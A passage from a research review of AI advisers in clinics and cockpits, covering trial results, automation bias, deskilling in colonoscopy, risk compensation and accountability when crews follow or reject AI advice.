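*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) measured patient outcomes in a trial with 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, without knowing which group the patient's officer belonged to. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

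| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |

The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

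The raw percentages are slightly worse with AI Consult, but the adjusted estimate favours it, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, accounted for 23% of the patients with the tool but only 9% of those without it. If treatment failed more often at such clinics for other reasons, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but Michigan Public's description of it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures could mislead readers, since the tool's group had more failures in total.

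Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a very large effect, a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 patients.

The officers' notes did improve. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the visits with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. More specific measures mostly stayed the same. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics to patients with a fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure.

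One reason may be that officers often did not follow good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28%. The trial therefore measured the effect of advice that officers often followed only in part.

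GPT-4o is also now far behind the best models. A newer model could give better advice, but that alone would not persuade officers to follow it.

### Why fewer errors may not mean healthier patients

The first study found fewer rated errors and the trial found no clear benefit to patients. These results are compatible because many primary care patients recover whatever the officer does, so most errors do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks.

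In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If 1 in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 1.4 failures per 1,000:

72 / 50 = 1.44

The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A real benefit of 1.4 fewer is within that range, but the trial could not have detected it. The 1 in 50 figure is only an assumption, but it shows how a substantial fall in errors can have a small effect on outcomes.

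Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may be more satisfied when they leave with a prescription, even one they don't need.

The less favourable explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool in two Nigerian clinics, in a way that could distinguish better notes from better care. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a plan, then received a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revision.

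The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They were not significantly more likely to order tests that would have detected one of the three conditions.

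The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Even though the workers had written their own plans first, they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought those plans closer to the physician's. Asking a crew to form its own view before consulting an adviser may therefore not be enough if the crew can't tell which advice is good.

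The model's feedback improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. The health workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so more highly trained staff might have used the advice better.

The Nigerian result weakens the case that higher-rated notes mean better care. AI Consult may still have affected care, because the Nigerian study involved different clinics, staff and tools. Researchers who test an adviser should observe the operation rather than rely on reports that the adviser helped to write.

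### Pilots who could ask and pilots who received warnings

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared a system that answered questions with one that gave warnings without being asked. They recruited 23 pilots to fly a heavily loaded light aircraft in a desktop simulator. Each flight began at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in extreme heat, which makes it harder for an aircraft to climb.

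Eleven pilots could question Claude 3 Opus, a language model with access to manuals and other aviation material. The other pilots had LISA, the researchers' own program, which monitored the flight and gave short warnings based on past accidents.

| | Pilots who could question the model | Pilots who received LISA's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| First flight: rejected the take-off after a partial engine failure | 0% | 80% |
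| Second flight: climbed high enough to clear the mountains | 36% | 100% |

On the first flight, the engine was turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. The reading was visible, but none of the pilots who could ask the model questions acted on it, and all of them took off and crashed. The main weakness of consultation in practice is that pilots have no reason to ask about a problem they have not noticed.

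By the second flight, nine of the eleven pilots had stopped using the model. The other two asked it a sensible question about the wing flaps, got a wrong answer that confirmed a common misconception, and crashed. Lowering the flaps slightly helps at take-off in most training aircraft, but this aircraft's handbook called for them to be up in these conditions.

The results probably exaggerate the advantage of unasked warnings. LISA received the aircraft's speed, engine power and position, while the language model received only the aircraft type and planned route. LISA also drew on records of past accidents, and the researchers designed both flights to resemble such accidents. A fairer test would give both systems the same live data and include dangers that LISA's designers had not prepared for. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether access to the language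 model made pilots less safe overall.

### The Stanford and US Air Force test

Researchers at Stanford University are developing a cockpit assistant that is closer to a safety oracle. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes their first prototype, which combined GPT-4o with aircraft manuals, weather reports and live data from a flight simulator. Pilots could ask it questions, but it also gave advice automatically when a major warning appeared.

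Three professional pilots tried an AI assistant in two emergencies. In one, fuel was draining unevenly from the wings. The assistant suggested there might be a leak and ranked the airports the pilot could divert to. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed shortly before landing, and the assistant advised the pilot to land anyway because more systems might fail if the flight continued. The pilots liked the comparison of airports but wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. A trial with three pilots can reveal design problems, but it can't show whether the assistant makes flying safer.

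The team then tested an assistant on a tablet with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. When a warning light comes on, pilots normally look through checklists and manuals to find the cause. The assistant searches these documents and returns guidance within seconds, according to *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026). The team used a full-motion simulator for failures too dangerous to stage in the air.

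Twenty-four pilots from the school also flew a real Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing faults. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results and planned to publish a paper. They do not appear to have published it, so the test is not yet evidence that the assistant helps.

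Once published, the results will be especially relevant because the pilots had to decide what to ask while flying a real aircraft. The researchers also studied which answers pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked. Pilots may do better on their second flight because of practice, so a fair comparison requires some to use the assistant on the first flight and others on the second. Pilots in test pilot training may also find and question faults more readily than the average airline crew.

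### European prototypes

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that the HAIKU project tested early versions of all its assistants. The most accessible findings are for the startle assistant. *FOCUS* reports that five professional pilots tried what is evidently the same system in an Airbus A320 simulator during two startling events. The pilots thought it would be a valuable addition to the cockpit, but their opinions do not show that they recovered faster or made fewer mistakes.

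CORDIS lists project reports on two rounds of testing for the remote tower and airport incident tools. Its list of HAIKU's publications includes no paper on the trials of either tool.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested several systems, including one with real two-person crews. In a simulator, seven crews used an app to choose an alternative airport after a technical problem. Eleven of the 14 pilots said it helped them decide faster (DLR, 2025), but DLR did not report decision times that could confirm this, or whether the crews chose safer airports.

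DLR's four-year LOKI project developed a similar diversion adviser, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System. Eighteen pilots tested it in an A320 simulator for Ternus's 2024 master's thesis. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) reports a later comparison of two displays, in which more information about how the system worked helped pilots judge whether their trust in it was appropriate, but did not necessarily make them trust it more. Helping pilots judge their trust is more useful than increasing it, provided that their judgements are accurate.

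LOKI's best-known result concerns a digital air traffic controller that shares tasks with a human one. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the pairs handled up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the current limit for an airspace sector. This is evidence for delegating tasks to a machine, and it measures capacity, not safety. In *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, DLR presents the system as a way for one controller to run a sector alone. Operators could therefore use the reduced workload to handle more traffic with fewer staff instead of to widen the safety margin.

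DLR has taken part in two other trials of cockpit assistants. Its *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights that four test pilots made in May 2025 in a light aircraft with a digital co-pilot called DARWIN. That autumn, 21 commercial pilots tried another assistant, AIR-DA, in a simulator so that researchers could study its effect on workload and situational awareness. Both projects are partly meant to prepare for aircraft with a single pilot. An assistant that replaces a second pilot must do more than advise, so success in that role would not show that it improves the decisions of a normal crew.

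### Ships and spacecraft

Evidence from ships is weaker. Companies such as Orca AI sell lookout systems that combine cameras with radar and AIS, and warn the officer on watch about vessels that may come too close. These systems mainly give alerts, and the claims that they reduce close encounters come from vendors and their customers. A shipping company that installs one may also start reviewing near misses with its officers, which could reduce close encounters even if the warnings had no effect. No trial comparable to Penda's appears to exist for a shipboard adviser.

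Space crews have a stronger need for an AI adviser, because a doctor on Earth could be too far away to answer quickly. In 2025, Google and NASA described a prototype medical assistant for astronauts on long missions. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed its answers on three cases (an ankle injury, ear pain and pain in the side) and rated its diagnoses as 74% to 88% likely to be correct. The assessment did not test whether a crew would make better decisions with the assistant.

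### How strong the evidence is

The table compares the main tests by where they took place, what they measured and who started the exchange.

| Test | Setting | Main measure | Who started the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, first version | Real clinics | Safety of the advice and final notes | Clinical officer |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | Real clinics | Errors in the notes | System |
| AI Consult, randomised trial | Real clinics | Treatment failure | System |
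| Nigerian clinics | Real patients, whom physicians treated separately | Quality of the plans, laboratory tests | Study procedure |
| Telluride flights | Simulator | Crashes | Pilot in one group, system in the other |
| Stanford and Air Force | Real aircraft with staged faults, and a simulator | Workload and diagnosis; no published results | Pilot |
| DLR diversion app | Simulator | Pilots' opinions | Pilots |
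| HAIKU startle assistant | Simulator | Pilots' opinions | System |
| LOKI digital controller | Simulator | Amount of traffic handled | Either side |

The randomised trial of AI Consult is the strongest evidence because it measured outcomes for thousands of real patients. Its results make a very large benefit unlikely in clinics like Penda's, but a smaller one is still possible. The Telluride experiment is much smaller and less realistic, but it is better evidence of whether people ask for help when they need it.

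None of these tests measured safety outcomes for a working crew that chose when to consult an adviser. Researchers could start to fill this gap in a simulator by giving some crews no adviser, some an adviser that only answers questions, and some an adviser that also gives warnings. All three groups should face the same mix of obvious and hidden dangers, and both advisers should have the same live data. Researchers could then separate the value of good answers from the value of warnings, and count how many crews never asked the adviser anything.

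## What consultation does to teamwork, skill and concern for safety

Most experiments with AI advice test one person at a time, but crew members guard against mistakes by checking one another. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and the flying pilot's actions. In an operating theatre, a nurse counts the swabs so that the surgeon doesn't leave one inside the patient.

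The safeguard works only if the person who notices a problem says so, and rank makes this harder. In a simulator study in the 1970s, captains pretended to lose consciousness during a landing, and nearly one in four co-pilots failed to take over. Crew resource management has since changed cockpits, and co-pilots would probably do better if the study were repeated. But from 2000 to 2020, most serious events in commercial aviation happened with the captain flying and the co-pilot monitoring, even though the two usually take turns flying. A likely reason is that co-pilots find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct co-pilots.

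### How an adviser changes the discussion

An adviser can make it easier for a junior crew member to object. Suppose the captain of the diverting aircraft favours the nearest airport, and the first officer is uneasy about the wet runway. Instead of challenging the captain's judgement by saying "I don't think we should land there", the first officer can propose a check: "Can we ask how far we'd roll if the braking is poor?" If the answer is alarming, the first officer can use it to support the objection.

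A single ally can make people much less likely to go along with a group that is wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, students went along with the group about a quarter as often. But Asch's ally was a person, and a machine may have less influence. At Überlingen, the copilot twice read out the collision-avoidance system's command to climb, and the commander still followed the controller.

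A captain can also use the adviser to end a discussion. If the captain asks "The nearest airport is within limits, isn't it?" and the adviser answers "yes", the captain can treat the matter as settled, and a first officer who still has doubts must disagree with both of them. An airline could let the pilot who doubts the plan word the question. It should also make sure both pilots hear the whole answer, since a captain who reads it alone on a tablet might pass on only the convenient part.

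Another danger is that each pilot assumes the other has checked the advice. Suppose a single pilot would check the adviser's fuel figure 80% of the time. If two such pilots decide independently whether to check, nobody checks 4% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If each pilot checks only 40% of the time because a colleague is there, nobody checks 36% of the time, which is worse than the 20% for a single pilot. The pair does better than the single pilot only if each checks more than about 55% of the time.

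Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. Skitka cites experiments by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when they watched a screen for brief flashes.

### Crews compared with individuals

Skitka tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on the same kind of tracking and monitoring task as in the experiment with 80 students. Everyone had the automated aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

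The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

Two independent observers should have done much better than one. If each missed 31% of the unannounced events, about 10% would be missed by both, or 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up in the experiment, though a reduction of half a missed event could have gone undetected. The partners therefore did not act as independent checks. They may have watched less carefully, missed the same events or noticed a problem without mentioning it.

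The students had none of the training that airlines give their crews, so pilots might do better. The researchers still found automation bias in a parallel study of professional pilots, evidently the one that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001. But all the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the researchers had no solo pilots for comparison and could not tell whether a second pilot helped.

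In each of Skitka's pairs, both people saw the same messages on the same screen. In a consultation, one pilot can ask the adviser while the other keeps flying, so the second pilot can form a view before hearing the answer. That pilot would be well placed to check the advice against the instruments.

### Groups that decide with AI

Discussion does not reliably filter out bad advice. In 2023, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues compared groups and individuals who received an AI model's recommendations while predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups that overturned a wrong recommendation were more confident than individuals who did so. Groups may rely on the AI more because, when several members agree after reading the same recommendation, they seem to have reached their opinions independently.

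In 2024, the same researchers gave groups a language model that acted as a devil's advocate. They tested four versions, which argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority view, and either responded to what people said or did not. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed signs of helping groups rely on the AI appropriately. The advocate usually added little to the workload that participants reported.

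These participants were not trained crews and faced no danger, but the design suggests that dissent could be useful in the cockpit. After recommending the distant airport, the adviser could give the best argument against going there. This would help most when the crew is already convinced by the recommendation.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than one who played devil's advocate. Crews may also learn to ignore an adviser that objects to everything. Its objections would be more informative if it raised them only when its own estimate of the risk differed from the crew's.

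Teams that include AI can still do better than people alone. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which mixed teams managed resources in a simulated crisis better than all-human teams. Pretending that the AI was a person did not improve performance, and it made people less willing to accept the AI's solutions.

### Bainbridge's argument

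Other effects take months or years to appear. The best-known account of them is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People are poor at monitoring, because their attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. They also get worse at taking over, because manual skill and the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly both decline without practice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

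Bainbridge added that operators of early automated plants had learned their skills by running plants by hand, so their successors would know less. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

The argument applies only partly to a machine that advises. Pilots don't have to watch a safety oracle between questions, and they still fly the aircraft. But they could lose practice in judging risk, and how much they lose depends on how often they ask and whether they think first. Pilots who start by asking where to land practise only accepting or rejecting an answer. They would still practise judging risk, and would get feedback that ordinary flying rarely provides, if they compared the airports themselves and then asked for a critique.

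Bainbridge's point about generations may be the most serious for consultation. A captain who has made diversion decisions unaided for 20 years can recognise odd advice, but a pilot who has always had an adviser may never have developed the judgement to question it.

### The endoscopists who worked with AI

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor decides what to remove. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

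In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it, in late 2021, with those done without AI in the three months after. Once the centres had the AI, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

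The share of examinations that found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so other differences between the patients could have gone unnoticed.

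Workload is another possible cause, since busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that colonoscopies rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the study covered only three months on each side of the change, so seasonal variation or an existing trend could also have contributed.

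The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per examination before the change (0.062) and after it (0.063). They found six cancers before the change and eight after it.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have developed a habit of waiting for its markers rather than lost the skill of finding adenomas, and a habit may be easier to reverse. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was on.

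In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. They argued that this becomes unsafe only when an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. A crew with a safety oracle always needs those skills, because the crew must judge every answer the oracle gives.

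In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating. They also warned that if regular use of AI weakens doctors' unaided work, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. The same could happen in a trial of an adviser if crews fly with it for months and then serve as their own comparison group. Researchers should therefore also measure how crews perform before they first use it.

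### The Norwegian follow-up

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

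| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Change in the odds of detection without AI | 31% lower | 7% lower | 3% higher |
| 95% confidence interval | 47% to 11% lower | 24% lower to 12% higher | 21% lower to 34% higher |

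The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian results make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for experienced doctors. But both studies are consistent with a fall of about 20% in the odds of detection, which in Norway would lower the detection rate from 28% to about 24%.

Other differences may also explain the results. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and a less careful search might miss mainly those. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than before, so they may never have come to depend on it. In Poland, the AI was on for some examinations and off for others throughout the later period, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Switching might encourage doctors to relax when the AI is off.

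The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, at least over a few months. A safety oracle may pose even less risk, because crews would consult it only occasionally, while the colonoscopy systems mark the image continuously and automatically. But consulting an oracle for years from the start of a career could have effects that neither study was long enough to detect.

### Safety as the machine's job

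Kirwan worries more about motivation than about skill. "Safety citizenship" is the readiness to look out for danger and act on it without being asked. A pilot shows it by reporting loose gravel on a taxiway, and a nurse by questioning a dose that someone else prescribed. European aviation relies on this attitude and often sums it up in the phrase "people create safety".

Kirwan takes the idea from Lees and Johnstone (2021), who list seven things that can erode it: unclear safety roles, conflicting roles, overload, job insecurity, the nature of the job, conflicts with colleagues over safety, and restrictive rules. An adviser could affect several of these. For example, a first officer may not know whether watching the weather is still part of the job.

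The underlying theory is that people take initiative when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of their actions. If a machine seems to handle safety perfectly, people may conclude that their own vigilance adds nothing. This loss of concern would make a safety oracle in particular less useful, because it helps only when someone notices a possible danger and asks, and a crew that left safety to it would ask fewer questions.

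Kirwan worried less about assistants with little autonomy, and early tests of HAIKU's startle and control-tower assistants showed no sign of harm to users' safety culture. But those tests were short and involved small groups, and people would probably lose their sense of responsibility over a much longer period. An airline could watch for this by counting the hazards that crews report without a prompt from the adviser.

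### Whether crews accept more risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had similar accident rates, and observers riding as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. A crew might likewise continue into worse weather because it can always ask the adviser for a way out.

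A machine's words may matter more than its presence. In 2021, Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues had 180 students play a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen but lost it if the balloon burst. Students took more risks when a robot encouraged them to continue, but a silent robot made no significant difference. Both studies are indirect evidence about crews, since taxi drivers and students do not have a captain's training or responsibility for passengers.

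Extra risk-taking can cancel the benefit of good advice. Suppose crews attempt 1,000 approaches in marginal weather, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of an accident. If an adviser halves the risk of each approach but crews then attempt 2,500, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

| | Approaches | Risk of each | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adviser | 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.20 |
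| With the adviser | 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 |

Each approach is safer, but the airline should expect more accidents. It might accept this because more passengers reach their destination, but it should make that choice knowingly. Accidents are too rare to show the change, so the airline should track safety margins instead. If crews start landing in stronger crosswinds or with less spare fuel after they get an adviser, they are accepting more risk. Researchers could test for the effect directly by giving crews the same borderline situations with and without an adviser available and counting how many continue.

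### How an adviser can strengthen a crew

Crews can also learn from an adviser. In Penda's clinics, officers with AI Consult triggered fewer red warnings over time on the software's first check of their notes. They may have learned to avoid the errors, but they may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid a warning.

Studies of colonoscopy disagree about whether such learning lasts. Pedersen and colleagues expected detection to stay higher after they removed the AI. The inexperienced doctors' raw rate did stay above its starting point, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences among the doctors and among the patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. The study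 compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

Marking a polyp shows a trainee where to look but doesn't explain why the spot matters. An adviser can do more. After a diverted flight lands, for instance, it could show the crew how the fuel and weather changed and what would have happened at the other airports. The crew would then get feedback on its judgement when nobody is busy.

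Software can help people notice problems even when it cannot solve them. HAIKU's researchers hoped machine learning would find patterns in one airport's incident records, but there were too few incidents. When they showed the data to operational staff at a meeting, the group soon found a pattern. A crew starting its shift could examine an adviser's list of recent incidents in the same way and decide what to watch for.

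Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built an AI coach to improve teamwork in two-person teams. It learns from practice sessions how people with different intentions behave, and uses this to infer what each person is trying to do during a task. When their plans seem to diverge, it prompts them to stop and think again. In a randomised trial on two simulated tasks, the coach significantly improved teams' performance with few interruptions.

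The coach could see the whole simulated scene, while each team member saw only part of it. A cockpit adviser may not have that advantage. The coach also interrupted without being asked. A safety oracle could do something similar if each pilot told it what they expected to happen next. It could then point out any differences, such as one pilot expecting to divert immediately and the other expecting to wait for a new weather report.

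### Training and unaided practice

Training can reduce overreliance but has not eliminated it. Skitka divided the students in the crew experiment into three groups, each with different instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about both kinds of error and told to check | 2.59 |

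Teaching students about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by a third compared with the usual training, but they still followed 43% of them. This training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Neither simply telling students to check nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made a significant difference.

Crews may learn more from seeing an adviser fail than from being warned that it can. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and a colleague trained 24 people to manage a simulated plant with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still incompletely. An airline could give crews wrong advice in the simulator, such as a fuel estimate based on an old wind report. The errors should be varied and not too frequent, so that crews learn how to check advice rather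 than simply distrust it.

Crews should train together, because many of the problems arise between people. In crew resource management training, a first officer could practise using the adviser's answer to challenge a captain, and a captain could practise asking for objections after a favourable answer. The pilots could also agree on who checks which facts, so that neither assumes the other has done it.

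Unaided practice protects the skills that consultation may weaken. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off, and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. For airline crews, the simulator is the safer place to do this. A crew could plan a diversion without the adviser, then ask for a critique and compare it with their plan.

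Airlines would have to combine results from many crews to detect a decline in skill. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%, and no single crew will make that many diversion decisions in a simulator.

Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge recognised in 1983. They can still teach general methods for unfamiliar problems, such as stabilising the aircraft, checking one instrument against another and keeping more than one option open. Crews should practise these methods without the adviser, because its advice is least likely to be reliable when a fault is unfamiliar.

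## Who answers for the decision

Some operations will end badly even when the crew has trained well with its adviser, and an inquiry will then have to judge how the crew used the advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan writes that this puts pilots in a double bind, the psychological term for a situation in which a person loses whatever they choose. If a pilot rejects the advice and crashes, people will ask why the pilot ignored it, and if the pilot follows bad advice and crashes, they will ask why the pilot trusted a machine.

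The manufacturer can make the pilot's position worse by arguing that the human remained in charge. Kirwan considers this argument disingenuous when an AI heavily influences its user. The argument is stronger for a safety oracle, because the crew may always reject its advice, but that freedom is of little use if they can't tell when the advice is wrong. Eding Yi similarly argues, in a discussion of air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

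### Four cases

Suppose the adviser recommends the distant airport to the two diverting pilots. They can follow or reject the advice, and it can be right or wrong. Here, advice is right if it names the less risky option, even if the flight then ends in an accident.

| Crew's choice | Advice | Likely verdict in hindsight | What a fair inquiry would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Right | No fault, unless there is an accident anyway | Did the crew check the facts that mattered most? |
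| Followed | Wrong | The crew trusted a machine blindly | Could the crew have found the error with the time and instruments it had? |
| Rejected | Right | The crew ignored a clear warning | What reason did the crew have, and how often had similar warnings been false? |
| Rejected | Wrong | Good judgement, if anyone looks at all | Did the crew have evidence against the advice, or was it lucky? |

In the second case, the adviser might have overestimated the fuel left on landing because it used an old wind report. If the screen showed the report's age and the crew had half an hour to spare, the inquiry could reasonably criticise the crew for not checking it. The designers would have more to explain than the pilots if the screen hid the age and the crew was dealing with an engine fire.

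The crew in the third case may have had good reason to disbelieve the warning, although this case looks worst for them. In the earlier example of rare hazards, only about 8% of the adviser's warnings were true, so a crew that disbelieved one would be right 11 times in 12. An inquiry sees only the flight on which the crew was wrong. The false-alarm rate is not a complete defence, though. If a two-minute check would have settled the question, the inquiry should ask why the crew did not make it.

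Flights of the fourth kind usually land safely, so nobody investigates them. But they are some of the best evidence of where the adviser fails, so airlines should ask their crews to report them.

Investigators find it hard to set aside what they know about the outcome. Kirwan's example is the first Boeing 737 Max crash, after which several pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. People accepted that the design had to change only after the second crash. Investigators could guard against hindsight by putting other crews in a simulator with the same information and the same advice, without telling them what happened. If most of them make the same choice, it is hard to call the original crew negligent. The test is imperfect because crews in a simulator expect trouble.

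### Where just culture strains

Just culture should protect a crew that made an honest mistake in any of the four cases. The definition Kirwan quotes protects front-line staff whose conduct is "commensurate with their experience and training".

The reference to training raises the question of what pilots should know about how AI fails. Nobody can expect them to become data scientists. Kirwan cites Marc Baumgartner and Stathis Malakis, who argue that employers are responsible for training air traffic controllers properly, and that it will be hard to blame controllers whose employers have not. By the same reasoning, an airline that gave its pilots only a one-hour briefing on a new AI adviser could hardly blame them for misusing it.

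The exceptions for gross negligence and wilful violations cause a different problem. Both terms imply a person who could have known better or had better intentions, and probably neither can apply to software. If the crew made an honest mistake and the adviser cannot be culpable, an inquiry that examines only those two will find nobody responsible.

However, people further from the operation may also share responsibility. A developer may have dismissed a bad test result, or a manager may have kept the adviser in service after crews reported errors. Yi argues that accountability should follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the regulator who approved the operation. Courts can already hold people away from the front line responsible. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company involved in the Überlingen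 collision, three of them managers.

Just culture also has limited force in a criminal court, where a prosecutor may not accept an employer's idea of an honest mistake. Kirwan therefore wants lawyers and safety specialists to develop arguments that would protect crews who made a reasonable judgement about AI advice, and to test those arguments in simulated cases before a real accident.

### How fear of blame turns advice into an order

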